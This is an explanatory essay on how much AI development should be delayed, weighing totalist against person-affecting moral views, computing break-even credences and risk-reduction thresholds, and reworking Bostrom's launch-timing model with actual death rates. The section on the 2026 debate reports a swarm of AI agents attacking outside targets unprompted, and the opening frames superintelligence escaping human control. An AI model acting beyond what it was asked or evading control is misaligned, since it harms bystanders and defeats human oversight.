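# Break-even credences between totalism and person-affecting views in decisions to delay AI

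## The choice to delay AI and the two moral views

Several companies are trying to build superintelligence, which roughly means AI that would outperform people at almost all intellectual work. Such systems might cure most diseases and slow or reverse ageing, but they might also escape human control and kill everyone. If further safety research lowers that risk, there is a reason to wait before launching them. But about 170,000 people die every day, according to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), and those who die during the wait lose whatever a successful launch would have given them.

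How long to delay AI depends partly on facts about risk and mortality, and partly on the moral question of whether only people who exist anyway count, or also the possibly far more numerous people who will exist only if humanity survives. Someone unsure of the answer can still ask what their break-even credence is, meaning how confident they would have to be in one answer before the right choice changed.

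### A one-year example

Suppose that a government could launch a superintelligent system today with a 20% chance of human extinction, or wait a year and reduce that chance to 19.5%. About 62 million people would die during that year (170,000 a day for 365 days), out of a world population of about 8.2 billion. Suppose also that everyone alive at a successful launch gains a very long and healthy life, which those who die before it miss.

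| | Launch now | Launch in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction at launch | 20% | 19.5% |
| Chance that humanity survives | 80% | 80.5% |
| Chance that an average person alive today reaches a safe launch | 80% | 79.9% |

The last figure is the chance of living through the year (99.24%) multiplied by the chance that the later launch goes well (80.5%). An immediate launch brings an expected 6,560 million of the people alive today to safety, compared with 6,551 million for a delayed launch. Waiting therefore improves the odds for humanity but slightly worsens them for people alive today.

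The example is artificial. It assumes a single moment of launch, though Bostrom grants that there may instead be a gradual series of advances and deployments. He keeps the single launch because it shows the structure more clearly. The example also leaves out rivals who might use the year to catch up, and dangers other than AI.

The 20% is a chance of *extinction*, the death of every human being. Much of the literature instead discusses *existential catastrophe*, which is any event that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. This includes extinction, but also a permanent worldwide tyranny. Most people alive today might still live roughly ordinary lifespans under such a tyranny, so on a view that counts only them, it would be much less bad than extinction. Someone who counts all later generations might think the two are about equally bad.

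Public estimates often blur the difference between extinction and other serious harms. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at the AI company Anthropic, put the odds of extinction, that AI will "kill all humans" within a decade, above 10%, according to The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two could greatly reduce "the risk that something goes seriously wrong", which also covers harms short of extinction. Below, launch risk always means the risk of extinction.

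A fall in risk also needs a stated unit, because a fall from 20% to 19.5% is half a *percentage point* but a *proportional* fall of 2.5%. The number of expected deaths averted depends on the fall in percentage points. Among 8.2 billion people, cutting extinction risk by half a point averts about 41 million expected deaths, whether the risk began at 20% or at 2%. A proportional fall of 2.5% from a starting risk of 2% is only 0.05 points, which averts about 4 million expected deaths.

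Writers who model safety research tend to describe risk reductions as proportions, since each round of work removes some share of the remaining risk. In one of Bostrom's models, a new safety test takes place each time the risk has fallen by 20% of its level at the last test. If the risk starts at 20%, the first step lowers it by 4 percentage points and the second by 3.2. A claim that a delay "cuts the risk by 10%" could therefore mean a fall from 20% to 18% or from 20% to 10%, and the larger fall would save five times as many lives in expectation.

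### Totalism and person-affecting views

*Totalism* is the view that an outcome is better the more total well-being it contains, including that of people who exist only if we act in a certain way. A totalist counts the many years of life lost in the 62 million deaths. But extinction would take the remaining years of 8.2 billion people and the whole lives of everyone who would have come later.

A *person-affecting view* counts only the welfare of people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. On such a view, extinction next year would be terrible because it would kill 8.2 billion people. The loss of later generations would add nothing to the harm, since those people would never exist to be deprived of anything. Future generations can still matter indirectly, but only because many people alive today care what happens to their grandchildren.

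Both views have defenders, and both face well-known objections. A totalist has to accept that an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller one whose members flourish, which the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. A defender of the person-affecting view has to explain why it would be wrong to bring a child into a life of unrelieved misery, if people who might never exist do not count. It is reasonable to find neither view fully convincing.

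Bostrom similarly distinguishes a person-affecting perspective, which for him concerns existing people, from an "impersonal" one, which also covers all the generations that our choices might bring about or prevent. Totalism is one of several impersonal views. Someone who values the survival of human civilisation for its own sake, without adding up anyone's well-being, also holds an impersonal view and would likewise consider extinction worse than a year of ordinary deaths.

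Person-affecting views differ over whose interests count. The narrowest version counts only people alive at the time of the choice. A wider version also counts children who will be born during the delay whatever we choose. About 130 million children are born each year, under 2% of the world's population, so the two versions give nearly the same answer for a one-year delay. Over thirty years, the wider version would add almost four billion people, most of them young, with much to lose from a bad AI launch and little risk of dying before a later one. The wider version can therefore justify longer delays than the narrow one.

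The wider version is hard to state. If an immediate launch ended in extinction, no children would be born during the year. Even a safe launch would disturb daily life so much that, within months, parents would conceive different children from those they would otherwise have had (Parfit's "non-identity problem"). Read strictly, then, "will exist whatever we choose" covers hardly anyone beyond those already conceived. The wider version therefore has to treat the children of the coming years as a group that will exist in some form, whichever individuals make it up. From here on, "the person-affecting view" means the narrow version, which counts people alive today.

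In the one-year example, the two views reach different conclusions from the same facts. Of the 62 million people who die during the wait, 80%, or about 50 million, would have lived to see a safe launch if it had happened immediately. The lower risk saves about 41 million lives in expectation. If deaths from heart disease and deaths from a failed launch count equally, waiting leads to a net loss of about 9 million lives among people alive today. A totalist accepts these numbers but also counts future generations, whose interests almost entirely favor waiting. This is because 62 million ordinary deaths over a year barely change how many people will ever live, while extinction would prevent anyone else from being born.

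The two views conflict only when a delay reduces the risk, but by too little to offset the deaths that occur in the meantime. If the year's delay had lowered the risk to 19%, the average person's chance of reaching a safe launch would have risen to 80.4%, and both views would favour waiting. Neither view would give a reason to wait if the delay had not reduced the risk.

Bostrom has written from both moral standpoints. By his account, a paper of his from 2003 showed that even very long delays in technological development can in theory be best from the impersonal standpoint, if they lower existential risk. The 2026 paper takes the person-affecting standpoint and finds that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting". *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of his 2014 book, had already noted that the person-affecting perspective favours speed, because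 present people are at risk of dying within the century and advanced technology might save them.

In *full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström treats Bostrom's 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom makes a weaker claim. In a note to the paper's forum version, he explains that he had also planned an impersonal analysis but left it out because of length, and that anyone who wants the best timeline all things considered must take other important factors into account. A result based on one moral view does not settle the question for someone who also gives weight to another.

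### Credence and expected choiceworthiness

A *credence* is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Someone who leans towards the person-affecting view but is far from sure might give it a credence of 0.7 and totalism 0.3. In this section, c is the credence in totalism and 1 − c is the credence in the person-affecting view. This assumes that one of the two views is right, which leaves out other theories, such as those based on rights or average well-being.

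The *expected choiceworthiness* of an option is its average value across moral views, weighted by the credence in each. To calculate it for launching now, one multiplies the value of launching on each of the two views by the credence in that view and adds the results. One then does the same for waiting and picks the option with the higher total. People ordinarily weigh uncertain outcomes in the same way, but with states of the world in place of moral views.

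Averaging the two theories' values requires a common scale. Without one, the average would mean no more than a sum of metres and kilograms. A natural scale is available here because both views can agree on how good it is for a given person alive today to survive until a safe launch. Totalism then counts other people as well. Some philosophers doubt that such comparisons between moral theories make sense. Others accept them but worry about where they lead, because the view with the most at stake can dominate the average even when one thinks it is probably false.

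The *break-even credence*, c*, is the credence in totalism at which delaying and not delaying are equally good. In the one-year example, a person should launch now if their credence in totalism is below c* and wait if it is above. If both views favour the same option, there is no break-even credence, and moral uncertainty does not affect the choice.

Under expected choiceworthiness, the break-even credence in totalism, c*, depends on how much is at stake under each view. Totalism counts future people, who may vastly outnumber those alive today, so c* can be far below one half, and someone who thinks totalism is probably false may still have reason to delay AI. Under a simpler rule, people would act on whichever view they found more likely, and the break-even credence would be one half in every conflict, regardless of the stakes.

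### The public debate of 2026

Amodei published his call to slow the improvement of AI models on 12 September 2026. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets without being asked to. Within days, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had backed him, according to Sharma's *From AI race to AI brakes* (2026). President Trump called the warnings "a hoax" and said that whoever wins with AI wins, The Week reported, while House Speaker Mike Johnson held that industries can regulate themselves. Beijing dismissed the calls as "fearmongering", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, outlines legislation to pace AI but rejects a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable".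 By then Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, as the Associated Press reported in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

Much of the debate over delaying AI is about who would get ahead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that the United States could slow down and keep more of its lead than people expect, because Chinese developers gain much of their progress from following close behind. This bears on whether a delay would work, but doesn't settle whether it would be worth the downsides.

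Townhall's opinion column *If Whoever Wins AI Wins, Why Are We Preventing It From Reaching* (2026) warns more directly that a slowdown could harm patients through missed insights and late diagnoses. This is an everyday version of the person-affecting case for speed. The case is weaker against a slowdown aimed only at more powerful models. Rodriguez (2026) points out in a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that people could keep using existing systems, which researchers have barely begun to exploit. But the cures that only a stronger system could find would still come later.

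Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, takes the opposite side and calls the stakes of over-regulating AI "minuscule" beside those of regulating it too little. That claim is easy to defend on totalism, but on the person-affecting view it depends on how much risk the slowdown removes, because 62 million deaths a year are not minuscule beside half a percentage point of extinction risk. Amodei, who wants the slowdown, has a personal reason to take those deaths seriously, since his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

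## What a year of delay costs people alive today

In the one-year example, waiting hurt people alive today when it cut the launch risk by half a percentage point and helped them when it cut the risk by a full point. The smallest reduction that makes a year's wait worthwhile for them is between those two figures and depends mainly on how many of them would die during the year.

### Deaths in one year

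The 62 million deaths in the one-year example come from Bostrom's round daily figure. Ritchie and Mathieu (2023), in *How many people die and how many are born each year?*, put the total for 2025 at 63 million. StatisticsTimes' *World death and birth rate* gives 7.64 deaths per 1,000 people for 2024. All three imply an annual death share, d, of about 0.76%.

This is slightly too high for a view that counts only people alive today, because some of the 63 million are babies born during the year. But fewer than 5 million children under five died in 2023, according to the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024*, and many of them were more than a year old. Even if we left out all these deaths, d would still be about 0.70%.

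### The smallest reduction that justifies a year's wait

Let p be the launch risk today and δ the number of percentage points by which a year of delay reduces it. If the launch happens now, the share of people alive today who reach the post-AI era is

1 − p.

If it happens in a year, they have to survive both the year and the launch, so the share is

(1 − d)(1 − p + δ).

Waiting is better for them when the second expression is larger than the first. Multiplying out and moving everything without δ to one side gives (1 − d)δ > d(1 − p), or

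δ > d(1 − p) / (1 − d).

With a 20% launch risk, the right-hand side is 0.0076 × 0.8 / 0.9924, or about 0.61 percentage points. The 0.8 is the factor (1 − p), included because people who die during the wait lose the benefits of a launch only if it would have succeeded.

| Launch risk today | Smallest reduction that justifies a year's wait | As a share of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.76 points | 76% |
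| 5% | 0.73 points | 15% |
| 10% | 0.69 points | 6.9% |
| 20% | 0.61 points | 3.1% |
| 50% | 0.38 points | 0.8% |
| 80% | 0.15 points | 0.2% |

As the launch risk rises from 1% to 20%, the threshold hardly changes in percentage points but falls by a factor of about 25 as a share of the risk. At a launch risk of 1%, a year of safety research would have to remove three quarters of the danger, which seems like a lot. At 20%, it would have to remove about a thirtieth. If the launch risk is below 0.76%, no amount of safety progress can justify a year's delay, because more people would die while waiting than a launch today would kill in expectation.

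The threshold is calculated for an average person alive today, but people's risks of dying in the next year vary widely. Bostrom puts the yearly death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries at 0.05% to 0.08%. If the launch risk is 20%, someone with a 0.07% death rate should want to wait a year for any reduction in that risk above about 0.06 percentage points. Someone with a 10% chance of dying this year would need a reduction of almost 9 points. Old and sick people therefore have a much stronger interest in an early launch.

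Because most people are young, a delay can improve most people's chances while lowering the average. Visic's *Population Pyramids for the World and 195 Countries* gives a world median age of 31.1 and puts only 10.6% of people at 65 or over. In the one-year example with a half-point reduction, waiting helps anyone whose chance of dying during the year is below about 0.62%. That probably includes well over half of the people alive, even though the expected number who reach a safe launch goes down. Adding up everyone's interests would still favor launching now, but a vote in which people considered only their own survival might favor waiting.

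### Deaths over ten, twenty and thirty years

For longer delays, applying the 0.76% again each year gives too few deaths, because the people alive today get older and no newborns join the group to keep its death rate down.

A better estimate starts from the UN's population projections. Anyone aged ten or older in 2035 was already alive in 2025, so subtracting the children under ten from the projected 2035 population gives the number of survivors from 2025. The estimates below use the world totals in StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026) and the counts of young people in *How many children under 5 worldwide?*, which both draw on the UN's 2024 projections.

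| Length of wait from 2025 | World population at the end | Born since 2025 | Alive in 2025 but dead by the end | Share of people alive in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 8.88 billion | 1.29 billion | 0.64 billion | 8% |
| 20 years | 9.42 billion | 2.61 billion | 1.42 billion | 17% |
| 30 years | 9.88 billion | 3.90 billion | 2.25 billion | 27% |

These numbers are approximate. The totals are interpolated between projected figures, such as 9 billion in 2037 and 10 billion in 2058, and the number of under-30s in 2055 is based on births staying near their present level. An error of 50 million in any total would change the share by about 0.6 percentage points.

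The yearly death rate among people alive today rises from about 0.8% in the first decade to 1.3% in the third, so each further year of delay harms them more than the last. At a constant 0.76% a year, 7% of them would die within 10 years, 14% within 20 and 20% within 30. Bostrom's formula for the best launch date instead uses a constant 2.5% a year, chosen so that people live 40 more years on average. That rate is more than three times the actual rate in the first year, and at that rate about 53% of people would die within thirty years, rather than 27%.

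The same threshold works for longer waits if d is the share of people who die during the whole wait. If launching now carries a 20% risk, a ten-year wait leaves people alive today better off only if it reduces the risk to about 13%. A twenty-year wait has to reduce it to about 3%. A thirty-year wait leaves them worse off even if it eliminates the risk, because the launch would then reach only 73% of them, compared with an expected 80% for a launch now.

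### What could make waiting cheaper

The calculation so far assumes that everyone who lives to see a safe launch stops dying. If AI would prevent only some deaths, only those count against a delay. If it would prevent half, for example, the threshold falls by half, from 0.61 to about 0.31 points. Bostrom assumes that medicine after a successful launch would lower everyone's death rate from the present 0.76% a year to that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%. This would prevent about nine deaths in ten and put the threshold at 0.56 points. He considers the assumption conservative, because superintelligence might also prevent many of the accidents, infections and suicides that kill young people.

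Treatments also take time to reach people. Bostrom points out that new medicines go through long clinical trials and then take more time to reach much of the world. He says this about AI systems that fall short of superintelligence, but treatments designed by a superintelligence might face some of the same obstacles. If so, many of the people who die during a year's delay would have died even without it.

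A lag between the launch of AI and the arrival of treatments doesn't by itself reduce the harm of delay. Suppose that treatments always arrive ten years after a launch. If the launch moves from 2027 to 2028, the treatments move from 2037 to 2038, and the people who die in 2037 miss them. About as many people miss them as would have without the lag, and they may be a slightly larger share of the survivors, since people alive today will be ten years older. Delay does less harm only if some of the preparation can go on during the wait. If governments used the year to build factories and set up trials, a year's delay to the launch might hold back the treatments by only six months, which would roughly halve the number of people who miss them because of the delay.

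Medicine could also advance without superintelligence. The United Nations expects global life expectancy to rise from 73.3 years in 2024 to 77.4 in 2054, and the estimates for ten, twenty and thirty years already include that progress. A breakthrough against ageing would matter far more. Bostrom calculates that if the rate of age-related decline fell by 90% within five years, 50 further years of safety work would carry a lower risk of death than ten years of waiting does now. If the death share itself fell by 90%, the threshold for a one-year delay would fall to about 0.06 points, so people could wait for quite small improvements in safety.

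Bostrom doubts that this will happen soon. If death rates change sharply around the time superintelligence becomes possible, he thinks they are more likely to rise, because somewhat weaker systems could help people make biological weapons or contribute to a major war. If the death share doubled, the threshold would double to about 1.2 points.

### Counting years of life instead of deaths

Counting deaths treats a child killed in a failed launch and a 90-year-old who dies the week before a successful one as equal losses. This is about right if AI would restore everyone to youth and keep them alive for centuries, since both lose centuries. It is a bad approximation if AI would leave people with fairly ordinary lifespans. To tell the two cases apart, we need to count years of life.

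Gregory Lewis's *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* estimates how many years of life people alive at the time would lose to extinction. It assumes a world of 7.6 billion people with an average age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5, so each person would lose 32.5 years on average, or 247 billion years in total. The UN projections for 2026 imply 8.3 billion people with an average age of about 34. With a life expectancy of 73.3, the same method gives 39 years each, or about 324 billion in total. The method is crude, because someone who has already reached 70 can expect to live well past 73, but 39 years is close to the 40 that Bostrom uses.

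Lewis asked whether preventing extinction is a good use of money even if future generations don't count. He assumed a 1% risk over the century, and that a billion dollars a year could remove a hundredth of that risk. Each year of life saved would then cost about $9,200, with a range from $1,500 to $26,000. He concluded that the spending would compare well with much of the health care that rich countries buy, but badly with the best global health programmes. He did not weigh the risk against a delay to new technology, and he mentioned the possibility of very long lives but left it out of his estimate.

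That possibility largely decides whether people alive today should want to wait. Suppose the launch risk is 20% and a year's delay would not reduce it. If we count only how many people reach a safe launch, waiting is a loss, since the share falls from 80% to 79.4%. But if the launch is going to fail, waiting gives almost everyone another year of life first. This is worth 0.2 years per person in expectation, or about 1.6 billion years across the world.

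But 0.76% of people die during the wait. If a successful launch would have added G years to each of their lives, the average loss per person is 0.0076 × 0.8 × G. The gain and the loss are equal when G is about 33 years. If AI would add less than that, people alive today do better to wait a year even if nobody makes any progress on safety.

Bostrom considers one case in which a successful launch raises the average person's remaining life from 40 years to 1,400, and another in which it rises only to 60, perhaps because ageing proves too hard to cure. In the first case G is 1,360, and the average person loses about 8.3 years from a year's delay, far more than the 0.2 years gained. In the second case G is 20 and the loss is only 0.12 years, so waiting brings a net gain. If the choice is instead between launching now and never launching, Bostrom finds that a launch lengthens the average life as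 long as the risk of extinction is below about 97% in the first case and 33% in the second.

If the delay does reduce the risk, each point of reduction also saves years of life. An average person who survives the wait has about 39 ordinary years left, plus whatever AI adds. The threshold becomes

δ > [d(1 − p)G − p] / [39 + (1 − d)G].

The numerator is the net loss from waiting with no safety progress, and the denominator is the number of years a successful launch after the wait would be worth to the average person. At a 20% launch risk, the threshold is 0.58 points if AI adds 1,360 years, close to the 0.61 from counting deaths, and about 0.30 if AI adds 100 years. If AI adds only 20 years, no reduction in risk is necessary.

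The case for launching early for the sake of people alive today therefore holds only if AI would extend their lives by decades at least. At a launch risk of 20%, curing cancer and heart disease would not be enough if people still died of old age in their nineties. The case also depends on how much people would value the extra years, so G should be smaller for someone who would care much less about their thousandth year than their fiftieth.

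### Does a fairly low launch risk favour speed?

Some people argue that concern for people alive today is a reason to speed up AI unless the chance of extinction is high, because an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be powerful enough to transform medicine. On this argument, someone who thinks extinction is more likely than not, or who is unusually averse to risk, has good reason to delay. But someone who puts the chance of extinction below about 15% should prefer to go faster.

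The threshold supports part of this, since at a launch risk of 1% or 2% waiting makes sense only if safety work is remarkably effective. At higher levels, the size of the risk alone does not determine whether waiting is worthwhile. At a launch risk of 15%, a year's delay is worthwhile if it removes more than 0.65 percentage points, or about 4% of the risk. At 50%, it has to remove only 0.8% of the risk.

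The 15% threshold therefore depends on an assumption about the speed of safety research. If each year of research removes 10% of the remaining risk, waiting a year helps people alive today whenever the launch risk is above about 7%. If it removes only 2%, the risk has to be above about 28%. A person who thinks that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone could reasonably want to wait a year or to launch at once, depending on what they expect researchers to achieve in that year. Because all of these figures count deaths, they understate the case for waiting, slightly if AI would add many centuries to people's lives and more if it would add only a few decades.

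Another objection is that most existing people would be distressed to learn that humanity was going to end, even if they expected to be dead by then, and a person-affecting view can count this preference. Defenders of acceleration reply that the preference can't be very strong, since people spend most of their income on themselves and their children and save little for distant generations. But that is weak evidence, because hardly anyone believes their own savings could affect whether humanity survives. People might choose quite differently if they could vote on a small delay that made extinction less likely.

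If each person cared about humanity's survival as much as about reaching the post-AI era themselves, the threshold at a 20% launch risk would fall from 0.61 to about 0.31 points. People who died during the wait would still lose their own chance of a longer life, but they would gain something from a safer launch. The half-point reduction in the one-year example would then justify waiting, even if the interests of people who do not yet exist were given no weight.

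## Models of the best launch date for people alive today

People alive today can use the one-year threshold to decide whether to wait another year, but not how many years to wait in all. In a working paper, Bostrom looks for the launch date that would give them the longest or best lives. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette because someone who refuses to play roulette is safe, while people who refuse to build superintelligence will die of other causes.

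### Launching now or never

In his simplest comparison, the only options are to launch immediately or never to launch. His limits of 97% and 33% on the acceptable risk come from comparing expected years of life with and without a launch. If x is the chance that a launch kills everyone, an immediate launch lengthens the average life when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or when (1 − x) × 60 > 40 if AI would add only 20 years. Better lives raise both limits. If each year after a launch were twice as good as a year now, they would be 98.6% and 66.7%.

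Launching now is better than never launching if the risk is below 97%, but waiting may be better than either, so Bostrom does not claim that anyone should launch at a 97% risk. At a 95% risk, an immediate launch gives the average person an expected 70 more years of life. If safety research removed 10% of the remaining risk each year, a launch after 15.5 years would give about 790 on his assumptions.

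### The timing formula

To find the best date, Bostrom uses the following quantities:

- t is the number of years until the launch.
- m0 is the yearly death rate before the launch, set at 1/40, or 2.5%.
- m1 is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, set at 1/1,400, or about 0.07%.
- p0 is the launch risk today.
- g is the share of the remaining risk that safety research removes each year.
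- r is the same rate in continuous form, −ln(1 − g). If g is 10%, r is about 0.105.

After t years the launch risk is p0 e^(−rt), and the average person's remaining years of life are

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0 t)) / m0 + e^(−m0 t) (1 − p0 e^(−rt)) / m1.

The first term is the time people live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of surviving the wait, e^(−m0 t), by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow a success. Setting the derivative of E(t) to zero gives the best launch date:

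t* = (1/r) ln[p0(m0 + r) / (m0 − m1)].

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best date is today.

If the launch risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, the expression in brackets is 0.2 × 0.1304 / 0.0243, or about 1.07. Its logarithm is 0.071, and dividing by 0.105 gives a best delay of 0.67 years, or about eight months.

The formula also implies a level of risk at which to launch, (m0 − m1) / (m0 + r), which does not depend on the starting risk, p0. People who agree about death rates and safety progress should therefore launch at the same risk, even if they disagree about how dangerous AI is today. The starting risk affects only how long it takes to reach that level. With 10% progress a year, the level is 18.6%, which takes eight months to reach if the risk starts at 20%, 9.4 years if it starts at 50% and 13.8 years if it starts at 80%.

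Faster progress does not always mean a longer wait. At a starting risk of 20%, people should launch at once if research removes 1% of the risk a year, wait 2.6 years if it removes 50%, and wait 1.3 years if it removes 90%. Very slow research makes waiting pointless, and very fast research finishes the job quickly. The longest waits come from high starting risks and slow but steady progress. (For a 95% risk falling by 1% a year, Bostrom's table gives 14.3 years. A commenter on the forum version noticed that the formula gives 31.4.)

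The assumed 1,400 years have only a limited effect on the best launch date. Raising the figure to a million or a billion years would shorten the wait in the worked case from eight months to about five, and at a starting risk of 50%, people would still wait about nine years. These results count against one critic's suggestion that such a figure would make an immediate launch best in all but extreme cases.

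People alive today also lose little by missing the best date. In the worked case, they can expect 1,120 years if the launch happens now and 1,120.8 if it happens after eight months. Waiting five years lowers this by a little over 2%, to about 1,094, but also reduces the chance of extinction at launch from 20% to about 12%. Someone who gives even modest weight to anything else that extinction would destroy could easily prefer to wait five years.

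### Discounting, quality of life and risk aversion

Many people care less about a year of life the further away it is. If they discount future years by 3% a year, the 1,400 years after a successful launch are worth about 33 present years, and an ordinary remaining life is worth about 18. In the choice between launching AI now and never launching it, the highest acceptable risk then falls from 97% to about 44%.

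Discounting at a rate of ρ also changes the term m0 + r in the timing formula to m0 + ρ + r. Bostrom finds that this lengthens the wait in the worked case from eight months to 2.6 years at a 3% rate and 3.8 years at a 5% rate. The effect is much larger when progress is slow. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, a 3% discount rate moves the best launch date from now to 29 years from now.

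Better lives after the launch have the opposite effect. If each year after it is twice as good as a year now, and the 3% discount rate remains, the wait in the worked case disappears. From a starting risk of 50%, the wait falls from 11.3 to 6.7 years, and to 4.1 if life becomes ten times as good. Even if life after AI were infinitely good, people should still wait when the risk is above about 34%, assuming that research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, because improving their chance of reaching that life would matter more than reaching it early.

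A large gain in quality of life can also reverse the effect of discounting, because impatient people want the better life to begin sooner. If life after launch is twice as good and the starting risk is 50%, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% shortens the best wait from 7.7 to 5.7 years.

People may also be averse to gambling with their lives. Bostrom points out that few would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. He models this aversion by valuing x discounted years of life at x^(1−γ)/(1−γ), so that each further year adds less than the one before. His main value for γ is 0.26, taken from studies of how people value length of life. When he adds this risk aversion to the version with doubled quality and 3% discounting, the wait in the worked case becomes 1.1 years, and the wait from 50% rises from 6.7 to 8.4 years.

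A γ of 0.26 represents mild caution. Someone with this value would reject the coin toss, but would accept up to a 40% chance of immediate death in return for doubling their remaining discounted life. A person who finds that reckless should want a longer wait than those in his tables.

### Phases of safety progress

Safety research is unlikely to advance at a constant rate. Researchers can't yet study the systems that will matter most, but once a superintelligent system is ready to deploy, they could examine it directly and use it to speed up their own work, which Bostrom calls a "safety windfall". In his scenarios, research then removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% or 10% for another five years, and 2% after that. Research in the first 16 months would remove almost half the risk.

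The best pause usually ends when one of these periods does. If the system is ready today and the launch risk is 20%, Bostrom finds a best pause of 1.3 years, which covers only the two fast periods. At a risk of 80%, the best pause is 6.3 years, which also covers the next period. The length of the pause therefore depends heavily on when progress is assumed to slow down.

This is the basis for the paper's advice to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose the system would normally arrive in five years, that people could speed up its arrival, and that research before then removes only 5% of the risk a year. At a starting risk of 20% or 50%, the best plan is to build it as soon as possible and then pause for 1.3 years, launching 3.7 years ahead of the default arrival date. At 80%, the best launch date is 2.2 years after the default. These results assume that the windfall would be just as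 large without the five years of early research. If researchers need that time to develop methods to use later on the finished system, rushing would waste part of the windfall.

Bostrom also considers safety tests that more dangerous systems are more likely to fail. The best plan is then to launch after enough passes and keep working after failures, instead of launching on a fixed date. Across his eight scenarios, testing shortens or lengthens the average wait by up to two years. It raises expected utility by at most 3.6%, partly because he assumes the tests are infrequent and not very sensitive.

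These models assume that a single decision-maker can choose the launch date. In practice, a pause might push development into less careful countries or become permanent. It might also let chips and algorithms improve so much that AI advances explosively once the pause ends. Bostrom sees fewer dangers in a pause by the leading developer, which ends when a competitor catches up, than in a government moratorium or an international ban. But he notes that the leading developers are at most a few months ahead.

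### Priority to the worse off

Some moral views give extra weight to the interests of people who are badly off. Bostrom argues that this would bring the best launch date forward, though he does not calculate by how much. Sick and old people are less able to wait for a safer launch, and people with miserable lives have less to lose from a failed one. He notes that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger, which would otherwise favor waiting.

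The argument depends on who counts as badly off. If it is people with few years left, old people get more weight and the launch should come earlier, but if it is people who have lived only a few years so far, young people get more weight and the launch should come later. Bostrom rejects the second idea with an example in which a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 without a therapy, and there is only one dose. He doubts that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim to it.

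On another view, it is bad to die before about 70, but living much longer than that adds little. This would make the best wait significantly longer, because young people could lose most of a normal life if the launch failed, and old people would gain little if it succeeded. Bostrom replies that extra years seem unappealing now because old age often brings illness and loneliness, which AI might remove. Even today, many old people value extra time highly. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would trade at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

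Bostrom ranks people by how long they would live without superintelligence, but one could instead rank them by how long they actually live. On that ranking, the about two billion children who would die in a failed launch would be very badly off, while most people who die during a delay would already have lived for many decades. Someone who cares most about preventing very short lives therefore has a reason to prefer the safer, later launch.

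### What happens with actual death rates

Bostrom uses a death rate of 2.5% a year, which gives people the right number of remaining years on average. That is enough to compare launching AI now with never launching it. But the best launch date depends on how many people die in the next few years, and the 2.5% rate is more than three times the actual rate because most people alive today will die decades from now.

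This explains why the wait in the worked case is so short. If 2.5% of people died each year, a year's delay at a 20% launch risk would have to reduce that risk by about 2 percentage points to be worthwhile. Research that cuts the risk by a tenth in the first year removes 2 points, so waiting and launching are almost equally good. At the actual death rate, the delay has to remove only about 0.6 points.

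If we replace the 2.5% annual death rate with 0.76%, the wait rises from eight months to 11.3 years. But a constant 0.76% is too low for long delays, since it implies that the average person has about 130 years left. A better calculation raises the death rate as people alive today get older. A rate that starts at 0.70% and rises by 0.024 percentage points each year fits the earlier estimates of deaths over ten, twenty and thirty years. The rule for when to launch stays the same, except that the death rate in the year of launch replaces m0.

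| Launch risk today | Share of risk removed each year | Best wait at 2.5% a year | Best wait at 0.76% a year | Best wait if the death rate rises with age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | None | None | None |
| 20% | 1% | None | None | None |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 11 years | 9 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 4.3 years | 4.3 years |
| 50% | 1% | None | 25 years | 10 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9 years | 20 years | 16 years |
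| 80% | 10% | 14 years | 24 years | 20 years |

When the model accounts for age, the best wait in the worked case is about nine years. Waiting that long lowers the launch risk to about 7.5% and raises the average person's chance of reaching a safe launch from 80% to 86%. It also raises their life expectancy from 1,120 to about 1,210 years. At Bostrom's death rate, the same wait would reduce life expectancy to about 1,030 years.

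The correction also matters in the versions with discounting, better lives after AI, and risk aversion. It matters less when life after AI is better, because impatience is then a further reason not to wait.

| Version of the model, for a 20% risk falling by 10% a year | Best wait at 2.5% a year | Best wait if the death rate rises with age |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9 years |
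| With 3% discounting | 2.6 years | 11 years |
| With 3% discounting and life twice as good | None | 2.4 years |
| With risk aversion as well | 1.1 years | 4 to 5 years |

The short pauses after a safety windfall depend more on the assumed death rate in some cases than in others. Bostrom reruns his scenarios with a death rate of only 0.07% before the launch. If the system is ready today and the launch risk is 20%, the best pause is still 1.3 years. The actual death rate lies between the two he uses, so it should give the same answer. At a launch risk of 50%, the lower death rate lengthens the best pause from 1.3 to 6.3 years.

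His general finding that a long wait is best only when the risk is high still holds. But where he recommends a wait of months or no wait, the best wait is often several years, even if future generations are given no weight.

### Objections to the models

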